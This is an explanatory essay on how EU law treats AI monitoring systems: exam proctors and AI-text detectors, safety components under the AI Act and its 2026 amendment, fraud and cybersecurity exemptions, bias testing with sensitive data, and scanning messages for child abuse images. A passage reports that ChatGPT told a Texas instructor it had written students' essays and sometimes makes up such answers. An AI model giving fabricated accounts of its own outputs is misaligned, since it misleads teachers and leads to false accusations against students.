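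Failing to catch cheats is unfair to honest students, but other failures affect people more directly. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio had trouble finding her face and that she had to take exams with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination. After the university supplied more evidence, the institute concluded in October 2023 that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software, but had handled her complaint badly. The Act will require vendors to build in logging, and good logs help both sides in a dispute like this.

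Researchers have studied detectors of AI-written text much more. Turnitin, which sells one of the most widely used detectors, said in 2023 that its tool wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if the tool rated it at least 20% AI-written. To keep the rate that low, the company accepted that the tool would miss about 15% of AI-written text.

Vanderbilt University put 75,000 papers through Turnitin's plagiarism checker in 2022, and calculated that a 1% error rate in Turnitin's AI detector could have meant around 750 false accusations. It switched the detector off in August 2023. If errors are random, a student who writes 40 honest essays over a degree has a 1 − 0.99^40 chance, or about one in three, of at least one false flag at that rate. But the errors probably aren't random. If they depend on how somebody writes, fewer students will be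 falsely flagged, but those students will be flagged repeatedly.

People writing in a second language may be one such group. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Many of the detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

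Those results don't apply to every detector. The TOEFL essays were short, and Liang and colleagues did not test Turnitin. Turnitin later tested its own detector on texts of at least 300 words and reported false positive rates of 1.4% for learners of English and 1.3% for native speakers. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram, a newer product and the best commercial detector they tested, made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages, while an open-source detector did far worse.

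Detectors vary greatly in quality, and schools will struggle to tell good ones from bad ones by their advertising. The AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems declare the systems' accuracy would help, but it probably won't apply to detectors that schools use only on coursework.

Many of the accusations involve coursework. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript listed her results as withheld while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university said the reported total was overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating them. It had stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

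On the Commission's current reading, a European university could run the same detector on the same kind of essay with none of the high-risk duties if the essay were coursework rather than a test. This distinction follows the wording of the Act but poorly reflects the potential harm, since a false accusation over a final-year dissertation can hurt a student as much as one over an exam.

### Whether schools will switch

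Critics worry that the high-risk duties will lead schools to give up their detectors or ask a general chatbot to judge students' work.

Some universities have given up detectors for reasons other than the AI Act. Vanderbilt and Australian Catholic University are outside the EU, and doubts about reliability were a large part of their reasons. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so no European university can yet have abandoned an exam monitor because it failed to comply with them, although some may be putting off purchases in anticipation.

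Data protection law has had a clearer effect on exam monitors. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus, partly because the university had processed students' biometric data without a proper legal basis. In December 2022 a French administrative court suspended a Paris university's use of TestWe after students objected to the surveillance. Both decisions predate the AI Act, so a lighter Act would not have prevented either.

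A university can replace an AI exam monitor with a human invigilator in the room, who has no duties under the AI Act. This is harder for distance-learning courses, whose students may live in other countries. Demand for supervised exams may also grow. *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* (Constantin, 2026) describes an MIT committee's finding that AI models can credibly do almost any undergraduate assignment. If universities respond by giving exams more weight than coursework, more of their assessment will take place in settings where AI monitors are classed as high-risk.

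Teachers have used chatbots as detectors, with bad results. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered yes for many, and he withheld the students' grades. At least one student cleared himself with his document's editing history. OpenAI warns teachers that ChatGPT cannot reliably answer whether it wrote an essay and sometimes makes up a response.

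The AI Act gives schools little reason to switch to chatbots for checking coursework. If a dedicated detector isn't high-risk when a school uses it on term papers, replacing it with a chatbot would make detection worse without reducing anyone's compliance work.

The incentive is stronger for grading. A product sold for grading exams will be high-risk from December 2027, while a general chatbot may stay outside the high-risk class if its maker consistently excludes that use. Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations that higher-education staff had with its chatbot Claude in May and June 2025, and found that about 7% involved assessing students' work. In nearly half of those, the user had delegated much of the task to Claude. This suggests that switching to a chatbot would be easy, but it isn't evidence that regulation drove anyone to switch, because the conversations took place well before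 the high-risk duties were due to begin.

As with proctoring, a university that officially adopted a general chatbot for grading could take on a provider's duties. Enforcing the rule against individual lecturers would be much harder, because a regulator would first have to find out that they were pasting essays into a chatbot.

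## AI safety components and bias tests under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies exam monitors as high-risk because they judge people, and another group of monitors as high-risk because they protect people from physical harm. An AI system that stops a machine before it injures somebody can therefore be high-risk, while the AI that makes the same machine run faster may have no high-risk duties.

### How protecting people makes a system high-risk

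Article 6(1) classifies AI in regulated products, such as machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and EU product law must require a third-party check before the product is sold.

Under the original Article 3(14), a component was a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure would endanger people or property. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission interprets a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. Its first example is monitoring for situations that could lead to physical harm. Supervising another system that performs a safety function also counts as a safety function, so an AI that checks a safety monitor is itself a safety component.

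The failure test can include AI that was not designed for safety. The Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. If a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, the software is a safety component. Software that only learns a family's heating schedule is not a safety component, because the worst a malfunction could cause is a cold house or a higher bill.

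A monitor therefore qualifies because of its purpose, while an optimiser qualifies only if its failure could do damage.

### A robot arm with and without an AI monitor

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes behind a fence, and an AI system adjusts the arm's speed to pack as many as possible. A conventional controller limits the top speed, and opening the gate in the fence cuts the power. The AI is not a safety component, because if it fails, the arm just packs fewer boxes.

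The factory then replaces the fence with a camera and a second AI system that stops the arm when a person comes near. The Commission lists a nearly identical system as an example of a safety component, while the speed optimiser still does not count as one.

Adding the AI monitor can also make the outside check mandatory. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023), which applies from January 2027, lets the makers of most machines certify their own products, but it always requires an outside check for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. It is unclear whether this phrase covers a model that stops learning before sale. If it does, adding the monitor meets both conditions of Article 6(1).

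The optimiser can become a safety component if the factory also removes the speed limit. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second. If the camera and arm together need 0.5 seconds to stop, the camera must spot the person at least 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres away. If the optimiser malfunctions and runs the arm so fast that stopping takes 0.9 seconds, the person can walk 1.44 metres before it stops. The arm could then hit them even though the camera worked correctly. The maker can keep the optimiser out of the class by restoring the speed limit, but can take the monitor out only by building it without AI.

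A good reason to regulate the monitor more strictly is that workers' safety depends on the camera once the fence is gone. Machinery law was already strict about such devices before AI. Makers of conventional devices that detect people near machines can certify their own products only if they follow official standards. If a factory keeps its fence because of the AI rules, its workers are no less safe.

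The rules could do more harm when the alternative is no protection. A company that wants to add AI person detection to a forklift that has none could face the same duties, although the forklift is legal without it.

The definition of a safety component also covers parts of an AI system. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm could qualify, since the Commission counts psychological trauma as harm to health. Qualifying has no effect in an ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot is not a regulated product. In a talking toy that needs a third-party conformity assessment, the filter could be high-risk, and so could the chatbot if its failure might harm a child.

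Some toy makers can avoid the outside check by following official standards, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the AI remains in the high-risk class. The amended Act lets these makers certify their own products only if they also follow standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements, and most of those standards do not exist yet.

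### Roads, water and electricity

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems can be high-risk even if no product law requires an outside check. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A water supplier could therefore remove such a monitor and still supply water. A separate EU law would still require critical operators to guard against disruption, but they could choose protection that doesn't use AI.

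The European Commission would limit point 2 to operators that a national government has formally identified as critical. Its examples of high-risk systems include water-pressure sensors and fire alarm controls in data centres. At an electricity company, an AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions would be high-risk, but one that forecasts demand would not.

The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It leaves out a predictive maintenance tool for roads partly because the tool is only one of several safeguards. But it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which it describes as an additional safeguard comparable to an emergency button. It leaves out a patrol robot in a heating plant because the robot can only detect problems, even though the Commission treats detection as a safety function in regulated products. A company whose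 monitor only raises alarms would struggle to predict how that monitor would be classified.

Point 2 can also cover generative systems. The Commission's examples include a real-time translation tool for public transport control centres and drivers, which qualifies because clear communication contributes to safety.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union amended these rules in July 2026 because the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. This concern had some basis. According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, early estimates put 5–15% of AI systems in the high-risk class, but between 33% and 50% of EU start-ups in a 2022 survey considered their products high-risk. These were the companies' own guesses, made before lawmakers had finished the Act.

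Article 3(14) still has both tests, but now defines a safety function by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of

- user assistance,
- performance optimisation,
- service efficiency,
- automation or convenience, or
- quality control.

Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1) if it needs an outside check only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

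The amendment does not change the classification of the robot arm's two AI systems. The optimiser was already outside the definition, though its maker now has a clearer text to rely on. The monitor is still a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The amendment therefore helps makers of systems whose functions are unrelated to safety, but the monitor still faces heavier regulation than the optimiser.

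The amendment may even have widened the asymmetry slightly. Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, while the definition of a safety function also includes risks to property. Read literally, the new rules could exclude an optimiser that might wreck an expensive machine without hurting anyone, but include a monitor designed to prevent that damage. A court might avoid this result because the amendment's preamble also refers to dangers to property.

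The amendment made a bigger change for machinery makers by moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, a list of product laws that largely replace the Act's high-risk duties with their own requirements. The robot's maker will therefore follow one set of rules instead of two. But the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

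These requirements will cover machinery AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), so they will apply to the AI that stops the arm but usually not to the AI that speeds it up. The AI Act's maximum fines will not apply, because national governments set the penalties under the Machinery Regulation. The list of AI Act rules to be copied into that regulation also omits the duties of deployers, such as the factory.

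The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, but the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 for infrastructure monitors and August 2028 for monitors in regulated products.

According to the law firm Cooley, the pressure for a wider amendment came partly from industry and national governments, which had complained about the Act's timetable and missing standards. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changing the AI Act and an aviation law but not the Machinery Regulation, so the machinery change came later, during the legislative process. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the narrower definition of a safety component among Parliament's amendments to the proposal.

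Lawmakers disagreed about which product laws should be covered. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disputes over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, including the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, so it does not show how many members opposed the changes to safety components.

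### Monitors for hackers and fraud

The Act leaves some monitors out of the high-risk class. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's examples include honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and a tool that detects intruders on an electricity grid's communication network. The electricity company from the earlier example would therefore have high-risk duties for the AI that detects dangerous faults but not for the one that detects hackers, even though hackers could also cause a blackout.

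Recital 55 gives no reason for this exclusion, but the Commission explains that a cybersecurity tool has no direct safety role. The tool in its grid example alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the physical grid. Another argument for the exclusion is practical: attackers change their methods quickly, and a defender that had to reassess its product after every major change could fall behind. Recital 54 similarly excludes biometric systems used only for cybersecurity and data protection.

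The exclusion in Recital 55 does not cover regulated products. An AI that protects an insulin pump from hackers could be a safety component, because its failure could endanger the patient. Digital Watch reports that the Commission had treated AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. Article 6(1c) may now exempt some of them from that classification, if the device needs a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety.

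The Act's second exemption is in point 5(b) of Annex III, which makes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness high-risk but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A monitoring tool that checks a loan applicant's payslips for forgery is therefore not high-risk, and has fewer duties than the system that estimates whether the applicant will repay.

The Commission would require fraud detection to be the tool's main purpose. If it is, the bank can also use the results in its credit assessment without losing the exemption. Tools that look for money laundering do not normally assess creditworthiness, so they do not need the exemption. They can become high-risk, however, if a bank links them to a credit-scoring system. Life and health insurance have no equivalent exemption. An insurer's pricing system is high-risk even if it also looks for fraud, although a separate fraud detector is not.

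Recital 58 gives little justification beyond the fact that EU law already provides for these systems. EU payment rules, for example, require banks to monitor transactions for fraud, so treating the monitors as high-risk would make those rules more expensive to follow.

The exemption could hurt people whom the tools wrongly suspect. Someone refused a loan over a supposedly forged payslip is also suspected of a crime. They still have rights under data protection law, but the tool's maker does not have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and logging.

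The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk model that used nationality as a factor. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The AI Act's entry on public benefits has no fraud exemption, so a similar tool that helped decide whether to revoke benefits could be high-risk.

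### Using sensitive data to test for bias

An overall error rate can hide discrimination. Suppose an exam monitoring tool checks 1,000 honest students and wrongly flags 20 of them, or 2%. It flags nine of the 900 students from the ethnic majority, or 1%, and 11 of the 100 minority students, or 11%. The developer cannot calculate those two rates without knowing each student's ethnicity.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. They don't include sex or age, so a developer can test for bias against women under the ordinary privacy rules.

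Guessing people's ethnicity from their names probably does not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. A developer can ask for explicit consent, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and students may not feel free to refuse their own university.

Article 10(5) of the original Act gave providers of high-risk systems limited permission to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. It did not cover deployers, such as a university that wanted to test its exam monitor, or makers of other AI systems, such as ordinary chatbots. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment replaced it with Article 4a six days before that date.

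Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of all AI systems and models. Unlike the high-risk duties, it already applies, so developers can start testing before those duties begin. They may use the data only where strictly necessary, and must

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work,
- limit re-use of the data and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes,
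- control and document who has access,
- keep the data from other parties,
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, and
- record why they needed it.

Some of these safeguards could make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a developer from giving the data to an outside auditor, and a small company may lack the expertise to run the test itself. Deleting the data protects people if somebody later breaks into the company's systems, but the company may have to collect it again when it updates its model.

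Data protection authorities supported the wider permission in principle but wanted tighter limits. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepted that undetected bias could pose a wider risk to the people whose data a system later processes, and even to society. But it objected to the Commission's proposal to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others.

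Lawmakers restored "strictly necessary" for both. For systems that are not high-risk, they also limited the permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for an example of such a system, and the amendment's preamble now mentions software that scores applications for public permits. The two bodies had also wanted the permission limited to sufficiently serious risks, but the final text does not expressly require this.

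The authorities had complained that the proposal left it unclear whether every AI company would have to test for bias. The final text says that Article 4a(2), which covers deployers and providers of systems outside the high-risk class, creates no such obligation. But providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias.

A chatbot maker that chooses to test for bias therefore takes on legal risks it could avoid by not testing. Misusing special categories of data can lead to a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for a high-risk provider that fails to examine its data for bias. The test could also leave the company with written evidence that its model discriminates.

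A company that does not test for bias can still face discrimination claims. Under EU equality law, a practice that unjustifiably disadvantages an ethnic group can be illegal even if nobody intended or knew about the effect. The person complaining must first present facts that suggest discrimination, which is difficult if nobody has run a test. If they succeed, the company must prove that it did not discriminate, and good test results could help.

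## Scanning messages for child abuse images in the EU, 2020 to 2026

A company that tests its AI for bias needs legal permission to use sensitive data, while a messaging service that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in private messages needs permission to examine the messages at all. In the EU, permission to examine messages comes from a temporary derogation, which suspends part of the confidentiality rules. There have been two periods without a derogation. The first began in December 2020, and reports of abuse linked to the EU fell by more than half within 18 weeks. The second lasted from April to July 2026, and the German police noticed only a slight fall.

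### How scanning works

The simplest method finds images already identified as abuse. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short strings of numbers calculated from confirmed images. When a user sends a picture, the service calculates its hash and checks it against the lists. Nobody can turn a hash back into the picture, so companies can share the lists without sharing the images.

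An ordinary computer hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. Services therefore use hashes that change only a little when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. Facebook released one such method, PDQ, in 2019. It reduces a picture to 256 ones and zeros that record its broad pattern of light and dark. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, and Facebook suggested treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer. A higher limit would catch more edited copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar. A match can also be wrong because somebody put the wrong picture on the list of known abuse images.

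Hash matching cannot find new pictures of abuse. Services look for those with classifiers, which estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse and make more mistakes than hash matching. Because so few pictures show abuse, even a 0.1% error rate can produce mostly false alarms. A company can raise the score that triggers a flag, but the classifier will then miss more abuse. It can also pay people to check the flagged pictures.

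Other classifiers look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. They search for suspicious patterns in the text of messages or in traffic data, which records who wrote to whom and when. The software might flag an adult's account for contacting dozens of children it has no connection to, even without analyzing the text of the messages.

### Why confidentiality law came to cover scanning

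The EU's ePrivacy Directive (2002) bars anyone other than the users from intercepting or monitoring a communication without their consent. It also restricts what companies can do with traffic data. But for 18 years it did not apply to most messaging apps, because it used the definition of a communications service in a separate telecoms law, which did not cover them. During that time, only general data protection law limited how these apps scanned messages.

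The EU then replaced the telecoms law with a new code that covers messaging, webmail and internet calls. The change took effect on 21 December 2020, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the exception now in force. Lawmakers wanted the same privacy rules to apply to messages however people send them. The 2002 directive itself has no exception for finding CSAM. It lets national governments create one, but some had not done so.

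The European Commission had proposed a temporary exception in September 2020, but negotiators failed to agree on it before the end of the year. Scanning therefore lost its legal basis when a definition in another law changed. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for companies' reports of CSAM, called this an unintended result.

### The first gap

Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU on the day the rules changed. Salla (2020), writing for the company in *Changes to Facebook Messaging Services in Europe*, explained that the directive prohibited messaging services from using data to detect child abuse material. Facebook kept checking other uploads and changed nothing in the UK, according to the BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules*.

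Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox, Yubo and Snap kept scanning (Newman, 2020, *Facebook stops child sexual-abuse scans after EU fails to agree*). They were subject to the same directive as Facebook. Several of them issued a statement that called the law ambiguous and argued that continuing was the only responsible approach.

According to NCMEC (2022), the number of EU-related reports had fallen by 46% three weeks after the change, 51% after six weeks and 58% after 18. NCMEC published these percentages without the weekly counts, so outsiders cannot check which weeks it used as a baseline or how much the numbers normally vary. Its yearly totals fell by 47%, from 1,046,350 reports in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021.

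Facebook's decision could account for most of this fall. The company filed about 20.3 million of the 21.8 million reports that NCMEC received worldwide in 2020. If other companies had kept reporting at the same rate, a 58% fall would mean that Facebook's private messages had produced 58% of the EU reports. That is plausible given Facebook's large share of the worldwide total, especially as it continued to report what it found elsewhere on its services.

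NCMEC acknowledged that other factors may have contributed. The period included Christmas, and 2020 was an unusual baseline because the pandemic kept people at home and online. One image can also produce many reports, so the totals can jump even if the number of abused children does not change. But these factors do not easily explain why reports fell in the EU while the worldwide total rose by 35%. If EU reports had grown at the worldwide rate, there would have been about 1.4 million in 2021, two and a half times the actual number.

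The yearly figures also suggest that reporting stayed low after the gap ended on 2 August 2021, when the first derogation took effect. If reports had stayed 58% below their 2020 average until then and returned to that average immediately afterwards, the 2021 total would have been about 34% lower than the 2020 total. The actual fall was 47%, so reporting recovered slowly, it fell even further after the first 18 weeks, or something else also reduced it.

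### The second gap

Lawmakers intended the first derogation to last three years while they negotiated a permanent law. When the negotiations took longer than planned, they extended the derogation to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years, and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, accepted the proposal without changes.

The European Parliament wanted a narrower derogation that would end in August 2027. Under the position set out in its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, services could look for grooming or previously unknown images only in targeted cases, after a user, a trusted reporter or a competent body had made a concrete report. Talks with the Council broke down on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation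 fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament voted against an extension, and the existing derogation expired on 3 April.

Germany's federal police, the BKA, had predicted a drastic fall in reports. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, also warned of harm to investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. On 4 April Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reported. Facebook, which Meta owns, had stopped scanning in 2020.

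*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the BKA still received more than 10,000 tips a month from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but the BKA told the site that it often fluctuates and that the agency had found no concrete link between the drop and the end of the derogation.

The BKA received 91,242 tips from NCMEC between January and May 2026, according to the German government's answer to a member of parliament in the Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2026). That is about 18,200 a month, compared with about 17,100 in 2024. April and May fell almost entirely within the gap, so a collapse like the one in 2021 would probably have made the average much lower.

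EU-wide figures might settle the question, but NCMEC had not published any for the second gap by late October. The newest data announced on its policy website, *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, covered 2025.

### What the two gaps can tell us

The second gap lasted 17 weeks, almost as long as the period covered by the 58% figure, and the same directive applied in both. If the law alone had determined how much companies scanned, reports should have fallen sharply again. The better explanation is that the law created a risk and companies chose whether to accept it. One large company refused in 2020, which was probably enough to remove most of the EU's reports.

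Continuing to scan was hardly safer in 2026, because Parliament had just voted against an extension and the companies' other legal arguments look weak. Meister reports that they relied on grounds such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. That Act limits liability for content but does not suspend the confidentiality rules. The directive allows monitoring with users' consent, but under EU law, consent must be given freely and for a specific purpose, and accepting terms of service seldom meets that standard.

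Meta may have changed its mind for several reasons. It had faced heavy criticism in 2021, it had spent years building its systems around the derogation, and this time three other large companies publicly took the same position on the same day. It also had less scanning to stop, because in December 2023 it had begun making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger, so that only the sender and recipient can read them. If Meta had stopped scanning in April 2026, reports might therefore have fallen by less than in 2021.

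The German figures are also a poor guide to the EU. A BKA chart shows that NCMEC's tips to Germany rose 41%, from 55,635 in 2020 to 78,601 in 2021, while reports across the EU fell by 47%. The first gap is therefore not visible in Germany's yearly totals. In a yearly total, a rise in the autumn can offset a fall in the spring, and the BKA and NCMEC may count reports differently.

The German totals combine tips about private messages with tips about public posts and stored files, which companies could keep scanning without the derogation. The totals would also barely change if a small company stopped scanning. If a chat service for teenagers that normally sent the BKA 50 tips a month switched off its scanner in April, the total would fall by about 0.3%. Small companies may be the most likely to stop because they have fewer lawyers and less money for a lawsuit than Google or Meta.

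The German figures show that large companies were willing to scan without the derogation for four months, when they had good reason to expect lawmakers to restore it. Meister is therefore wrong to conclude from them that the derogation is unnecessary. Relying on companies to scan without it is also a problem, because a confidentiality rule that the largest companies openly disregard gives users little protection.

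### The conditions since July 2026

The Council revived the derogation, and Parliament voted on it again at second reading on 9 July. At that stage, rejecting a text requires a majority of all members, not just of those voting. The EU adopted it on 23 July with an exemption for encrypted messaging, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, has applied since 31 July and expires on 3 April 2028.

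It does not require anybody to scan. A service that chooses to must

- scan only as far as is strictly necessary to find, report and remove child sexual abuse,
- use the least privacy-intrusive technology that the industry has,
- assess the risks to people's data and consult its data protection authority first,
- keep errors as low as possible and correct them without delay,
- have people oversee the technology,
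- tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain,
- delete data once it no longer needs them, and within 12 months of finding suspected abuse at the latest, and
- publish a report every year.

Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but it must not be able to work out what a message is about. This condition is hard for a modern language model to meet, because it detects grooming well largely by working out what people are talking about. Software for detecting grooming must also rely on objective risk factors, such as the users' age difference and whether one of them is likely to be a child.

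The regulation requires each service to publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology, the amount of data it processed, and what happened to users' complaints, but it sets no maximum error rate. The first reports are due by 31 January 2027. They could be useful evidence, since companies have so far had little reason to publish comparable error figures, and the Commission must now give them a standard reporting form.

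The regulation requires an employee to confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, but not an image that matches a known hash. The difference makes sense because classifiers are wrong much more often than hash matching, but it also makes new images more expensive to find, and generative AI is increasing their number. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, points out in *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) that hash matching cannot recognise an image that a generator has just made. A service that wants to catch such images must use classifiers, which make more errors, cost more in staff and expose more of users' pictures to strangers.

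Companies that were already using a scanner before the regulation took effect have extra time to complete the consultation with their data protection authority. They have until the end of March 2027 if they began it within a month and cooperate with the authority. This applies even to companies that scanned during the gap, but the regulation does not make that earlier scanning lawful. Companies must also find their own ground under general data protection law for scanning now, because the regulation does not provide one.

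A service that doesn't scan has none of these duties, though both kinds of service must keep users' messages confidential. The asymmetry is clear, but the alternative under current law is a ban on scanning without consent, rather than unconditional scanning. The directive lets each member state set its own penalties, so the risk of getting the conditions wrong also varies by country.

### Encrypted messages

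The new regulation excludes any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", which the earlier derogation did not. A company cannot scan encrypted messages on its own servers because it cannot read them. The words "will be" matter more, since they extend the exclusion to scanning by software on a user's phone that checks a picture before the phone encrypts it.

The IWF recommends that method, which it calls upload prevention. It argues that checking a picture before encryption leaves the encryption intact, just as checking a file for viruses does. Critics reply that a message is no longer private if the sender's phone inspects it for somebody else, even if it is then encrypted. They also worry that a government could later order companies to scan for other material. The European Parliament and Council sided with the critics for now, and their preamble warns that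 criminals and others could exploit any weakening of encryption.

Because of the exclusion, a company that encrypts all its messages has no scanning to document, no error rates to publish and no images for its staff to review. These conditions are unlikely to be the main reason companies encrypt messages, since users want privacy and security, but they do add work for companies that leave messages unencrypted and scan them.

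### Conversations with chatbots

The derogation covers services that people use to communicate with each other. Under the telecoms code, such a service must enable a direct exchange of information "between a finite number of persons", who choose the recipients. A chatbot isn't a person, so a private conversation with ChatGPT probably falls outside both the derogation and the confidentiality rule it suspends.

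No EU court appears to have decided whether the directive covers conversations with chatbots, and the 2026 regulation doesn't mention them. The preamble to the code includes some communications between a human and a company, so a user's lawyer could argue that someone who types into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI. But OpenAI would then be a party to the conversation, and the directive mainly protects the parties from outsiders.

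The answer could be different for a chatbot that also carries messages between people. ChatGPT has offered group chats since November 2025, and messages between their members look much like messages on WhatsApp. OpenAI could argue that group chat is only a minor feature of a different service, and the code excludes such features. A chatbot inside a messaging app raises the reverse question, because the app is clearly a communications service but one participant in the chat is a machine.

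If the usual reading is right, an AI company can check prompts and generated images for CSAM without the derogation. It only has to follow general data protection law, which requires a lawful ground and limits data collection to what is necessary. A messaging service that runs the same classifier on the same image must follow that law and also needs the derogation. The stricter rule therefore applies to companies that monitor conversations between people, but not to a company that monitors its own generative system.

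### The privacy case

Scanning affects everyone who uses a service, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. The preamble to the 2026 regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and that companies cannot justify it merely by having done it before 2020. A telephone company that listened to every call for signs of a crime would face the same objection, even if a computer did the listening and kept little of the audio.

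Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, calls on lawmakers to reject message scanning and look for less intrusive methods. It notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor repeatedly found that the temporary rules failed the tests of necessity and proportionality. In the authorities' view, lawmakers bear the burden of proof and have not met it after several years of scanning.

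The German police figures are some of the best evidence for this view. BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the police and the government's commissioner on child abuse, reports that NCMEC sent Germany 205,728 tips in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not. In the first five months of 2026, about 40% of tips, or some 36,500, were not relevant.

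Each of those tips may mean that someone's private pictures went to a company, then to an organisation in the US and then to the police. Donata Vogtschmidt, the member of parliament who asked for the 2026 figures, objected that such tips intrude on the intimate lives of minors in particular. The tips also take up police time. The BKA's president has described his staff as overwhelmed by the number of reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. He added that the BKA passed cases to state police forces about 16,000 times in 2024, far fewer than the number of relevant tips, although several tips can concern the same suspect.

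The 48% is a share of tips, not of scanned messages, so it does not measure the scanners' false positive rate. If companies scanned a billion messages and sent 100,000 irrelevant tips, they would have wrongly reported 0.01% of the messages. An ordinary user is unlikely to be wrongly reported, even though police find no crime in nearly half of the tips they open. An irrelevant tip is also not always a scanner error, because it can correctly identify an image that is illegal in the US but not in Germany, or one whose subject might be 17 or 19.

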